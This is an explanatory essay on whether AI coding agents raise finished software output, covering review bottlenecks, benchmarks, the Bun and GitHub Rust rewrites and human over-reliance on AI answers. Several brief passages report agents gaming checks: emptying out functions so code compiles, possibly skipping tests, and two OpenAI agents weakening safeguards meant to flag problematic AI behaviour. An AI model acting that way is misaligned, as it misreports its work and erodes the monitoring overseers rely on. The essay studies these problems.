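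That independence makes the template valuable, and it also lets one engineer serve hundreds of builders. A shop might not need any engineers. The start-up Wabi, whose app lets people make small apps by describing them, plans to handle security, privacy and maintenance for all the apps its users make. A few such platforms could govern a great deal of software with few engineers.

### A thousandfold engineer and her colleagues

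The main objection to this view is that AI will concentrate the work in a few people by making each of them more productive. Eugenia Kuyda, the founder of Wabi, makes this objection in Platformer's *This founder isn’t hiring junior engineers anymore*, where she calls the hope that AI will increase demand for engineers a fantasy. Her previous company, the chatbot maker Replika, had more than 100 people. She is building Wabi with 10 to 15 stars, supported by contractors, and thinks a billion-dollar company needs no more than that.

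Kuyda's argument is about how much output a company loses when its best engineers help others. Before agents, an excellent engineer might have produced ten times as much as an ordinary one. If she spent a tenth of her week helping an ordinary colleague, the company lost one ordinary engineer's weekly output and gained the same amount from him. Kuyda thinks the best people now produce a thousand times as much as ordinary ones, so the company would lose 100 times what it gains.

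The calculation assumes that agents multiply the best engineer's output a hundredfold and leave her colleague's unchanged. The OpenAI team's experience suggests otherwise. Lopopolo reports that the team merged an average of 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, and that throughput, to their surprise, rose as the team grew from three engineers to seven. A shared harness may explain this, since each rule an engineer adds helps everyone's agents. But the newcomers were OpenAI engineers rather than ordinary colleagues, and seven people is still a small team for a million lines of code.

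Participants at the Thoughtworks retreat likewise described pairs or trios supervising large fleets of agents, within groups of about ten that keep people from becoming isolated. This is close to Kuyda's soccer team. If small teams become the norm, many engineers will have work only if there are many more teams.

Collina expects cheaper software to create new kinds of work because much of the new demand is local. He predicts that a restaurant that needs a booking system, or an accountant who needs a client portal, could never afford custom software before but will now call a "software plumber". He imagines one called Sofia, whose clients include a manufacturer, a group of dental practices and a wine distributor. She is good at finding out what her clients need, builds it in a few days and can come round when it breaks, though she is no expert on large systems. A star engineer in San Francisco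 would have little reason to compete for that work.

However, he predicts that large companies will need less outside labour. He says a company that once hired 20 outside developers for 18 months now needs one senior architect for two days a week, alongside its own staff. Over the same 18 months, that is a fiftieth of the outside labour, so consultants would need 50 times as many such projects to have as much work.

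Some engineers don't expect to find a place in either market. In *I don't know if my job will still exist in ten years*, Goedecke (2026) writes that he may find a lucrative niche supervising agents or may have to leave the industry. Sofia's prospects are better as long as her clients would rather explain a problem to her than to an agent, but Wabi and its competitors are trying to make the agent the easier choice.

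## Does human review still limit how much software ships?

The hope that cheap software will create work for people depends on faster coding leading to more finished software. Two groups of economists have tested whether it does, one by following developers on GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code, and the other by following companies. Both found that AI agents increase the amount of code people write much more than the amount of software they finish.

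### Measuring an agent's effect on a developer

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers using their public work on GitHub and confidential records from Microsoft, GitHub's owner, of who used GitHub's AI tools. They studied autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer who watches and approves what they do, and agents that work on a task independently and then submit a pull request.

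Developers often try a new tool just as they get busy, so a before-and-after comparison would count work they would have done anyway as an effect of the tool. To avoid this, Demirer and colleagues used a matched event study. They paired each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active over the previous 12 weeks and who opened a pull request around the same date a year earlier. Someone who began using Claude Code in early June 2025 might have a match from early June 2024. The economists chose matches from the previous year because a developer from the same year might have been using AI without leaving any trace. For 30 weeks, they compared each person's weekly output with that person's average over the preceding 11 weeks, then subtracted the match's change from the adopter's.

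The table shows average effects for weeks 21 to 30, after the first burst of experimenting. A commit is a saved set of related changes. The last row is the sum of the rows above it.

| Rise after adoption | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests | Projects worked on | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 228% | 36% | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Agents alongside the developer | 741% | 109% | 65% | 26% | 20% |
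| Agents working alone | 658% | 34% | 72% | 14% | no estimate |
| All tools together | 1,628% | 179% | 148% | 53% | 30% |

Demirer and colleagues estimate that agents that work alongside the developer raise releases by 20%. Adding the 10% from autocomplete gives 30%, the combined effect of the tools since 2022. Agents that work alone add nothing to that total because they couldn't publish a release themselves. *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article in Pipeline Mag, cites larger increases from the same paper, 240% for commits and 80% for projects, but the same 30% for releases. Those figures apparently come from a revision covering more than 500,000 developers.

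The 20% is an average of quite different results. Developers who adopted Claude Code published 29% more releases, while the estimates for GitHub's interactive agent and for OpenAI's Codex were close to zero. Demirer and colleagues suggest that Claude Code's adopters may have been more sophisticated programmers, who would have gained more from any tool.

The percentages are also averages over people, which makes them larger than the change in total output. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, their average gain is 55%, but together they produce only 11% more. Agents working alongside developers raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter and by 62% among the most active quarter.

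To check whether busy spells explained the gains, the economists ran the same comparison on two tools that don't use AI. Subscribers to GitHub Pro, a paid account, showed no lasting effect. Developers who took up Docker, which packages software so that it runs the same way on any machine, eventually made about 23% more commits than their matches. The gain for agents was 109%, so busy spells can explain only a modest part of it.

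The release figure is less reliable. It covers only people who had published a release in the 11 weeks before they adopted a tool, about 14,000 of roughly 121,000 agent users. It also does not measure growth within each release. A project that publishes a new version every month could put twice as many improvements into each one without changing its release count.

### Drafts and reviewers need each other

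Economists use the elasticity of substitution to describe how easily one input can replace another. If it is high, more of one input makes up for less of the other. If it is near zero, the inputs are like left and right shoes, and extra left shoes are useless without right shoes to match.

Suppose the online shop's team turns 10 drafts of code and 10 hours of a reviewer's time into 10 finished changes a week, and that the two inputs matter equally at the start. Agents then produce more drafts, but the reviewer still has 10 hours. The number of finished changes depends on the elasticity:

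| Elasticity | Twice as many drafts | Ten times as many | Unlimited drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 12.1 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| 0.5 | 13.3 | 18.2 | 20 |
| 1 | 14.1 | 31.6 | no limit |

At an elasticity of 0.25, the team finishes a few more changes, perhaps because the reviewer can choose the best drafts from a larger set. After that, extra drafts add almost nothing. If the reviewer's hours doubled along with the drafts, the team would finish 20 changes at any elasticity.

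The formula behind the table says that A times as many drafts give this many times as much finished work:

(w × A^r + 1 − w)^(1/r), where r = (e − 1)/e

Here e is the elasticity and w is the weight of the drafts, which is 0.5 in the example. With an elasticity of 0.25, r is −3, so doubling the drafts gives (0.5 × 1/8 + 0.5)^(−1/3), or about 1.21. At an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes A^w.

Demirer and colleagues treat the path from code to release as five steps. Developers write lines of code to make up a file, group related files into a commit, bundle commits into a pull request, build a project from many pull requests, and publish a release. At each step, someone has to add effort to the output of the previous step. The economists found that an elasticity of 0.25 and a weight of 0.75 best reproduced the pattern for autocomplete, which speeds up only the writing of lines.

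These two numbers fit the measured rises fairly well. Starting from autocomplete's 228% rise in lines, the formula gives rises of 54% in files (51% measured), 30% in commits (36%), 19% in pull requests (11%), 13% in projects (14%) and 9% in releases (10%).

By the same numbers, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9%, so autocomplete had already achieved nearly all the gain possible from faster code-writing alone. Agents working alongside developers raised releases by 20%, so they must also help with later steps. Demirer and colleagues reach a similar conclusion because agents' effects on intermediate output (files, commits and pull requests) are much larger than the formula predicts.

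The elasticity is a rough estimate. Demirer and colleagues call the exercise suggestive and do not claim to have identified how software production works. They fitted two parameters to five data points, using a tool from 2022, and assumed that every step has the same elasticity. They also held fixed the effort people put into each later step. The earlier Amdahl's law calculations gave larger gains because they let developers move the hours saved on coding to their other work.

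The low elasticity of 0.25 is good evidence that code needs checking and assembling before it is worth anything, but not that humans must do the checking. The second input in the formula is whatever effort goes into the next step, and people supplied nearly all of it when autocomplete arrived. If agents could supply it as well, both inputs would grow together and the limit would disappear.

### More apps, but no more use

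A release on GitHub may have no users, so Demirer and colleagues also counted new apps in four marketplaces. On Apple's App Store, developers published between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 until early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000 by mid-2026. The number of new Android apps had been falling for years, but recovered from about 42,000 a month in January 2025 to about 60,000. The number of new programs on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, changed little.

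Use of the new apps did not rise with their number. In the three marketplaces where the economists could measure use, they totaled the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. The totals for Apple and Android apps were roughly the same in 2025 as in 2024. Chrome's total fell, continuing a decline that began before agents arrived. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%, and the share of new Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

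Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps have not noticeably benefited consumers, even by giving some of them a niche app that suits them better. This goes a little too far, because if the number of new Apple apps doubles while the share that reaches ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, a third more apps reach ten ratings than before. People may be dividing the same amount of attention among more apps, and some people may be better off as a result.

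The economists can't tell whether the new apps are poor or just hard to find, and they have barely a year of data on apps built with agents. The marketplaces they studied also leave out most of the software that the optimists have in mind, such as a returns page for an online shop or a booking system for one restaurant. Their finding is a reason not to treat the surge in new apps as proof that people want much more software, but we can learn little from it about the software that companies build for themselves.

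### What happened inside 718 companies

Many public projects on GitHub have a single developer and no reviewer, so the drop between code and releases there could have causes other than review, such as the time it takes to decide what to release. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, measured code review directly. Their data come from Jellyfish, whose software shows managers what their engineering teams are doing. The August 2026 version covers about 300 million work events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026, including code changes, tasks, calendar meetings and the use of three AI coding tools.

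Chen and Stratton compared firms that adopted agents at different times, using a staggered difference-in-differences design. Suppose one firm adopts them in March and a similar firm waits until October. Over the summer, pull requests rise by 35% at the first firm and by 10% at the second. The estimated effect is the difference, 25 percentage points. The study combines many such comparisons, which remove changes that affected all the firms at once, such as a general improvement in tools.

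The method works if the firms that adopted agents early would otherwise have developed like those that adopted them late. Chen and Stratton argue that they probably would have, because the adoption date depends on how long security checks, legal approval and small trials take, which varies between firms for reasons that have little to do with their growth. But managers who were already trying to speed up their engineers might also push the trial through faster, and some of the effect attributed to agents would then be due to the managers' other efforts.

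After a firm adopted agents, its engineers added 30% more lines of code, made 20% more commits and opened 23% more pull requests. Earlier AI assistants, which suggest code or answer questions, had raised the same measures by 12%, 9% and 5%. Of those three smaller increases, only the one in commits was statistically significant. The gains from agents are far smaller than those found on GitHub, probably in part because Chen and Stratton count a whole firm as an adopter even if only some of its engineers use the tools.

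Chen and Stratton measured finished work using Jira, a program in which teams list their tasks. The refund rule would be one "issue", which the team resolves once the code is running in the live shop. A whole new returns system would be an "epic". Neither count rose significantly after firms adopted agents, and they could rule out a rise of more than 12%. Agents might have led teams to put more work into each issue, which would hide a gain, so they used machine learning to predict how long each issue would take an engineer. They found no sign that issues had grown.

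Employment didn't change measurably either. Chen and Stratton could rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in firms' total staff, counted from LinkedIn profiles. For engineers, counted as people active on Jellyfish, they could rule out only a fall of more than 13.8%, so a firm with 200 engineers could have lost 20 of them because of agents and still fit the data.

### Longer reviews and more revisions

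Chen and Stratton attribute the missing output to code review. After firms adopted agents, average review time rose by 49%, comments per pull request rose by 35%, and the share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for changes rose from 13% to about 25%. These figures come from Pipeline Mag's report on the August version.

As a rough illustration, suppose a firm used to open 100 pull requests a week, of which reviewers accepted 87 as they were and sent back 13. With agents it opens 123, and reviewers send back about 31. About 92 now pass the first time, only 5 more than before, and the other 18 extra pull requests need another round of work.

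One possible reason reviewers send back more code is that the drafts are worse. Pipeline Mag favours this explanation because the average pull request had not become larger. Companies have also become stricter. One junior engineer's firm began requiring senior approval for AI-generated code after such code caused outages, the engineer told Chen and Stratton. Only one senior colleague could approve changes on the engineer's project, and that colleague had time to review the engineer's work about once a week. When review is that limited, faster coding mostly adds to the code waiting for approval.

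Chen and Stratton updated the paper on 14 November with data up to August 2026. Woodruff (2026), a software writer, summarises the new version in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. The results have moved in a direction that matters for engineers:

| Effect of adopting agents | August version (data to March 2026) | November version (data to August 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
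| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +36% |
| Resolved issues | no significant rise | +14%, borderline |
| Review time | +49% | +56% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +39% |

The two figures for review time may not measure quite the same thing, since the later one runs from the opening of a pull request to its approval. The set of firms has also changed. But with five more months of data, the estimated change in finished work went from close to zero to a probable rise of about 14%, which the August version had narrowly ruled out. Finished work is still growing less than half as fast as pull requests.

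In the November version, Chen and Stratton also estimate that the labour firms put into coding fell by 22.7%, while the labour they put into review rose by 43.4%. For a developer who used to spend 17% of the day coding and 5% reviewing, like those in the 2019 Microsoft survey, that would mean about 13% and 7%. Review would take up more than half of the time that agents saved on coding.

Woodruff wrote that most teams respond to large amounts of AI-written code by rubber-stamping it, but he withdrew the claim a few days later, after reading the paper. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly, which suggests that the extra review was catching faults. He cautions that the companies studied pay to have their engineering measured and are probably more disciplined than most, so reviewers elsewhere may be reading less carefully and approving more. The paper also has no data on outages.

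### How long the limit could last

In both studies, code is getting through human review more easily than it used to. Agents working alongside a developer raised releases twice as much as autocomplete did, and agents have probably begun to raise the number of resolved issues, on which earlier assistants had almost no effect. Among developers who adopted Claude Code in its first weeks, Demirer and colleagues found that the effect on commits jumped after Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025. They saw no similar rise among early users of autocomplete, whose model stayed the same during that comparison. This suggests the effect grew because the tools improved, not because people learned to use them better.

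Both studies mostly cover tools that are now old. Nobody in the GitHub study adopted an agent later than December 2025, and only the November version of the company study has data from this summer. GitHub recorded 7.38 billion commits in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier (Smith, 2026, *Coding Agents Broke Git's Scaling Math. GitHub Is Rebuilding to Keep Up*), so reviewers probably face far more code now than either study measured. They may also have better help reviewing it, but in March AI review tools appeared on only 10.8% of pull requests at the 718 firms, even though nearly 80% of the firms had used one.

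Teams with the best agents still found review slow this summer. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* reports that Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Claude Code at Anthropic, said in June that writing code and tests rarely slows her team down any more, but verification, code review and security do. It also describes data on 28 million runs of automated checks at CircleCI, which tests and releases other firms' code. Activity on unfinished drafts was high, but the amount of code reaching the main version of projects was flat or falling.

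Whether the limit lasts depends on what causes it. If reviewers are slow because agents' drafts need repair, better agents will fix most of the problem. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer and his co-authors expect AI to ease the bottlenecks as it improves. A shortage of people who know the code is harder to fix. In the November data, people already familiar with the code did 82.8% of reviews, and a company can't hire outsiders who already know its code. It could reorganise so that more engineers know each part of the system, but neither study covers enough time to show how much that would help.

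Companies also choose to impose some of this limit. A company that requires a senior engineer to approve every AI-written change has chosen to ship more slowly, and it can drop that requirement. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents are already good enough to replace human inspection, and Meta lets its systems merge low-risk changes without a person. The field studies can't show what would happen if most companies did the same, because they cover a period when people still did most of the reviewing.

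In Chen and Stratton's simulation, as Woodruff reports it, software output in 2031 would be about 1.6 times today's level if review continues at its current pace, and would then stop growing. If review sped up as much as coding, output would be about 4.4 times today's level. These projections come from a model fitted to a few years of data, so the exact numbers deserve little trust, but managers will notice the gap between them. Woodruff worries about how they will try to close it. Smaller changes and better tests would let people review faster, but so would approving more changes without reading them. Either would shorten the time to approval, which is how companies measure review.

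## Are agents taking over deciding and checking?

The field studies of shipped software cover a period when people still decided what to build and read most of what agents wrote. Several groups have since measured how well agents do on work closer to deciding and checking, and the scores are rising quickly. How much these scores mean for engineers depends on how much someone had decided before the agent started and who judged the result.

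### Fixes that a maintainer would accept

Older coding benchmarks count a fix as correct if it passes the project's own tests. In the best-known one, SWE-bench Verified, an agent receives a real bug report from an open-source project and tries to fix the bug. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared such results with the judgements of maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. An agent that scored 60% would have written acceptable fixes for only about 30% of the bugs. METR doesn't present the gap as a fundamental limit, because the agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and didn't get the chance human contributors have to revise their work after feedback.

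Agents did better in 2025 when people supervised them. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 567 pull requests that developers had made with Claude Code in 157 open-source projects. Maintainers merged 83.8% of them, and 54.9% of those needed no further changes, so about 46% of the total were merged as submitted. The other merged pull requests needed more work, often on bugs, documentation or the project's conventions. The developers had chosen the tasks, and they tended to give agents documentation, tests and refactoring (tidying code without changing what it does).

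FrontierCode is a benchmark from Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) say in *Introducing FrontierCode* that they want to measure whether a project's maintainer would actually merge a change. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains how an earlier version worked. An agent got a copy of a project and one reported issue, and worked without help. Cognition then ran tests the agent hadn't seen and applied criteria that maintainers had written. The criteria covered whether the fix worked, whether it broke anything else, how clean it was and whether it followed the project's conventions.

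Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, which Cognition released in October 2026. This was the best result in the comparison Anthropic published in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The score is close to the 46% of pull requests that needed no changes in 2025, but the agents in FrontierCode work alone, on issues Cognition chose for their difficulty.

The test still leaves out much of the deciding. Before the agent starts, someone has decided that the issue is worth fixing, and the maintainers have written down what a good fix looks like. At the online shop, the equivalent would be giving an agent the finished refund rule and then having the accountant mark its work against a checklist.

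### Work that a client would accept

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests agents on 240 longer projects, only some of them software. Professional freelancers had already completed the projects, which come from fields such as architecture, video animation and game development. Half took the freelancer more than 11 hours. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with the freelancer's. The score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

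In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. In Anthropic's November 2026 comparison, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

Clients can already have reason to try an agent first, even if it succeeds less than half the time. Suppose a freelancer charges $1,000 for a project, an agent's attempt costs $20, and a person needs an hour, worth $100, to inspect the attempt. If the client tries the agent first and hires the freelancer whenever it fails, the average cost is $1,095 at a success rate of 2.5% and about $707 at 41.3%. Trying the agent first saves money if it succeeds more than 12% of the time.

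The saving depends on the hour spent inspecting the work. A client who can't tell good work from bad would get worse work than the freelancer's in 59% of cases. Each project also begins with a written brief, so the index doesn't test whether an agent can work out what the client needs.

### Tasks that agents finish unaided

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often coding agents finished tasks given to them by the company's researchers without anyone stepping in. It groups the tasks by how long a person would probably have taken. For tasks of two to four hours, the estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

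Success rates varied greatly with the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, which means watching for problems while a model trains. They succeeded 25% of the time when writing the code that runs a finished model for its users. Monitoring is a kind of checking, so the 79% rate is evidence against the view that all checking will stay human. But monitoring is probably an easy kind of checking, because researchers often know in advance which warning signs matter.

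OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate. If a researcher gave agents equal numbers of monitoring and serving-code tasks, those two rates would produce an overall success rate of 52%. If three-quarters of the tasks were monitoring, the overall rate would be about 66%, even if the agents hadn't improved. The change could also have lowered the overall rate, if researchers gave agents harder work as they came to trust them.

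This summer, people still intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, according to OpenAI's September figures (Gear Live, 2026). By October, agents were doing an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays' worth of work per researcher each day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Nobody can follow that much work step by step, so researchers have to choose which parts to check.

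Deciding what to research is harder to score, and the evidence on it comes mainly from interviews. OpenAI's researchers criticised their agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said that Codex had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their own advantage in ideas would last. A few recollections about two models can't establish a trend, but they suggest that agents have begun to influence what a team tries next.

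Anthropic estimates that Claude leads about a quarter of the company's AI research and development, a broader kind of work. The share was below 1% in February. The Rundown AI explains that "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The person still chose the task, and Claude supplied some of the ratings used in the estimate.

### What one engineer did while agents rewrote Bun

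Two large rewrites show in more detail how people and agents divide the work. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, now works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), he describes how agents translated Bun's 535,496 lines of code from Zig to Rust in 11 days in May, using a version of Claude that Anthropic hadn't yet released.

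| Stage | What the agents did | What Sumner did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the project | Nothing | Chose Rust because its compiler rejects many of the memory errors that kept causing crashes, and chose a direct translation with no redesign |
| Setting the rules | Wrote a translation guide and a table of how long each piece of data must stay in memory | Discussed the rules with Claude for about three hours, then read both documents |
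| Trial | Translated three files | Checked the method before running it on all 1,448 files |
| Writing | Wrote up to 1,300 lines a minute, with up to 64 agents at once and two AI reviewers for each author | Watched the output and changed the instructions when agents undid each other's work |
| Repair | Fixed about 16,000 compiler errors | Noticed that agents were emptying out functions to make them compile, and had the reviewers reject such workarounds |
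| Testing | Fixed failures until every test passed on six platforms | Confirmed that the tests had really run, tried the program himself and merged the change |

Agents made many decisions while translating Bun, including how to reorganise code with circular dependencies. Sumner says there were only two big questions, whether to translate everything at once and how to keep Bun the same program, and he settled both. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that people move to higher-level decisions as agents take over the smaller ones. It also shows how few higher-level decisions may remain, since one engineer made them for more than half a million lines of code.

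Checking also shifted to a higher level. The new version added about a million lines, which would take one person roughly 2,500 hours to read at 400 lines an hour. Sumner instead checked that the AI reviewers were catching differences between the two versions, and read a lot of the code side by side himself. When something went wrong, he usually changed the agents' instructions and let them fix the code.

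The rewrite of Bun from Zig to Rust worked well, fixing 128 old bugs, but it introduced 19 known new ones, which the team has since fixed. In one, agents translated a check that runs in every version of the Zig program into a Rust check that is left out of the version users receive. That check also updated a list of files, so a feature worked for Bun's developers but broke for some users. In another, an agent left in a temporary number that cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects hit the limit. More than a million automatic checks and two AI reviewers per change had missed both bugs.

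Sumner estimates the work would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year, and that the AI would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Willison calls the project "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering", which suggests that not everyone could have got the same result just by asking an AI for it.

### GitHub's rewrite, and why a port is easier to check

GitHub moved the program that runs its Copilot agent from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14.5 weeks. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the team replaced the old code piece by piece in 128 pull requests, with automated tests and human review, and connected the new parts to the old ones so it could keep releasing new versions.

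In *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (2026), Jovanović notes that headlines credited the rewrite to one engineer and $120,000 worth of AI use. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) gives a fuller account, in which one engineer drove most of the work with a team's support. That engineer estimated that the rewrite would once have taken a whole team a year or two. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026), Stephen Toub writes that a rewrite this size "wasn't affordable before agents".

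Reading all of GitHub's new code at 400 lines an hour would have taken 2,000 hours, or three to four people working full time for the whole project. A large company could afford that.

Sumner translated everything at once because, in his experience, a gradual rewrite fills a program with temporary code. GitHub instead worked gradually and kept shipping. Tests could not have settled the choice, because the finished program could pass every test either way. People chose based on their experience and what their users could tolerate.

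Both projects were ports, so unlike most new software, they had an existing program to check against. When an agent was unsure what the new code should do, it could find the answer in the old code. Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, so they could check both the Zig and Rust versions. The rewrites are therefore strong evidence that agents can carry out and check a huge job when the right answer already exists, as it does in the replication training that Barnett and his co-authors proposed.

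Success at porting and upgrading old programs is much weaker evidence about new products. The online shop, for example, has no older refund system that already gives the right answer for every mixed order. The OpenAI team that started from an empty codebase had to turn users' feedback into criteria before its agents could check anything. But porting and upgrading is a substantial part of engineers' work, so losing it to agents would matter even if new products stayed harder to automate.

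### AI reviewers for AI-written code

The two reviewers assigned to each author in the Bun project were also Claude. Sumner thinks that any author, human or model, is biased towards getting a change merged, so he showed the reviewers only the change, without the author's reasoning, and told them to assume it was wrong. They caught faults in code that compiled and looked plausible. In one case, an agent had released memory immediately after passing it to another component that had not used it yet.

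How much such a reviewer helps depends on how good the drafts are and on whether the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the author. Suppose agents write 100 changes, half of them good, which is roughly the best rate on FrontierCode 2.0, and an AI reviewer approves 80% of the good changes and catches 80% of the bad ones. The third row assumes that the reviewer shares half of the author's blind spots, so half of the bad changes always get past it.

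| Situation | Good changes merged | Bad changes merged | Good share of merged changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Reviewer makes independent mistakes | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| Reviewer shares half of the author's blind spots | 40 | 30 | 57% |
| Independent reviewer, and 90 of the 100 drafts are good | 72 | 2 | 97% |

The last row shows why AI review is likely to spread, since a mediocre reviewer is enough when nearly all the drafts are good, and drafts are improving. But the third row is a reason for caution, because if the shop's agent treats a gift-card payment as cash, a reviewer built on the same model may well make the same mistake. Companies can reduce this risk by reviewing with a different model or adding checks that don't use a model. For example, Bun's team runs a fuzzer around the clock, which is a program that feeds software unusual input to make it fail. It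 has run Bun's parsers 100 billion times, and the failures it found have led to about 15 pull requests, which Claude writes and people review.

Agents can also damage the checks themselves. OpenAI disclosed in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, EconoTimes reports. On a smaller scale, Sumner made sure that his agents hadn't got the tests to pass by skipping them. Keeping the checks out of the agents' reach takes someone who understands the system well enough to know where agents could interfere.

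For now, companies often stop agents just before a change takes effect. The Rundown AI describes an example from Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair, and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer only had to answer yes or no, and Anthropic could remove that step without further progress in AI.

### Where the measurements stop

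Agents are clearly taking over the job of checking work against an existing standard, such as a test suite, a project's conventions or an older program. They are also taking over the many small decisions inside a project. Engineers who spend most of their time on either kind of work will probably have less of it to do.

There is no comparable evidence that agents are getting better at setting the standard. Maintainers wrote the criteria for FrontierCode, clients wrote the briefs for the Remote Labor Index, and Sumner decided that Bun should be rewritten and must stay the same program. Anthropic reported large gaps between Claude and people in choosing goals, and OpenAI's interviews suggest the same, except for the insights that Codex contributed. But neither company has published a score for this that can be tracked over time. Voss says he hasn't seen anyone automate these decisions, but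 that is partly because hardly anyone has tested agents on them.

The gap has the same cause as the grading problem in training. A decision about what to build may take a year to prove right or wrong. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure as models improve, even though they are among the abilities researchers study most closely.

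No one seems to have compared human and AI reviewers on a large set of the same production changes and counted the faults each missed. Companies could do this fairly cheaply by having both review a sample and then waiting to see what breaks. Without that comparison, managers are guessing when they decide whether to keep human review.

Testing how well agents make decisions would take longer. Researchers could recruit 200 small shops that all want fewer complaints about returns, give half an engineer with agents and the other half only agents, and compare complaints, costs and repeat customers a year later. By then, the agents in the study would be several versions out of date.

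## Can people answer for code they no longer write?

Someone who answers for software must be able to tell good work from bad. An engineer who can't do that adds only her name to an agent's change, and she takes the blame for failures she had little power to prevent. Most senior engineers learned to judge code by writing it and repairing their own mistakes. They now do much less of this, and many beginners may never do much of it.

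### Accepting a confident wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested what people do when an AI system misleads them. They used seven puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

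In the first experiment, 121 people solved the puzzles alone and 238 could ask ChatGPT. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation. People working alone solved 46% of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71% when it was set to be right and 32% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on about half of the puzzles, and when it gave them a wrong answer, they adopted that answer about 80% of the time. People with the chatbot were also more confident than those working alone.

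Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer without forming a view of one's own. Someone who uses a calculator and then checks whether the total looks plausible hasn't surrendered in this sense.

Pay and feedback reduced surrender, but people still accepted most of the chatbot's wrong answers. In the third experiment, some people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group without pay or feedback.

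Suppose agents write 1,000 code changes, of which 50 have a serious fault. At these rates, a reviewer who behaved like the unpaid group would reject 10 of the faulty changes and about 118 of the good ones, while one who behaved like the paid group would reject 21 and about 74. Real reviewers should do better, because they know the subject and can run the code. But they work with agents that are right far more often than Shaw and Nave's chatbot, which makes checking feel less worthwhile. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a more reliable system can be the best choice, but a reviewer who always defers isn't checking the code.

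In *Cognitive Surrender*, Osmani (2026) describes scanning and approving an agent's 600-line pull request with sensible names and passing tests. Somewhere in the middle, the agent has changed the order of steps in a database operation. He thinks such approvals make later ones worse, because anyone judging the next change must first work out what the last reviewer skipped. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that customers say many pull requests get "skims rather than deep reads".

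### How well people understand code an agent wrote

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, asked 54 computer science students to build a variation of tic-tac-toe as a web page. Some used an agent that edited their code. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, general examples, so they had to write the code themselves. None of the students knew they would be quizzed afterward.

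The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but they scored much lower on questions about their own program, such as what a piece of it was for. In a final task, everyone had to add features without the agent. The agent users did slightly better, but they had started with more complete programs. After adjusting for that, Balepur and colleagues found that the agent users did worse.

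Students who knew more about web programming built better pages with the chatbot, but nearly everyone built a good page with the agent, so the quality of a page no longer showed how much the student knew. An employer who judges applicants by their finished programs would have the same difficulty telling how much they know.

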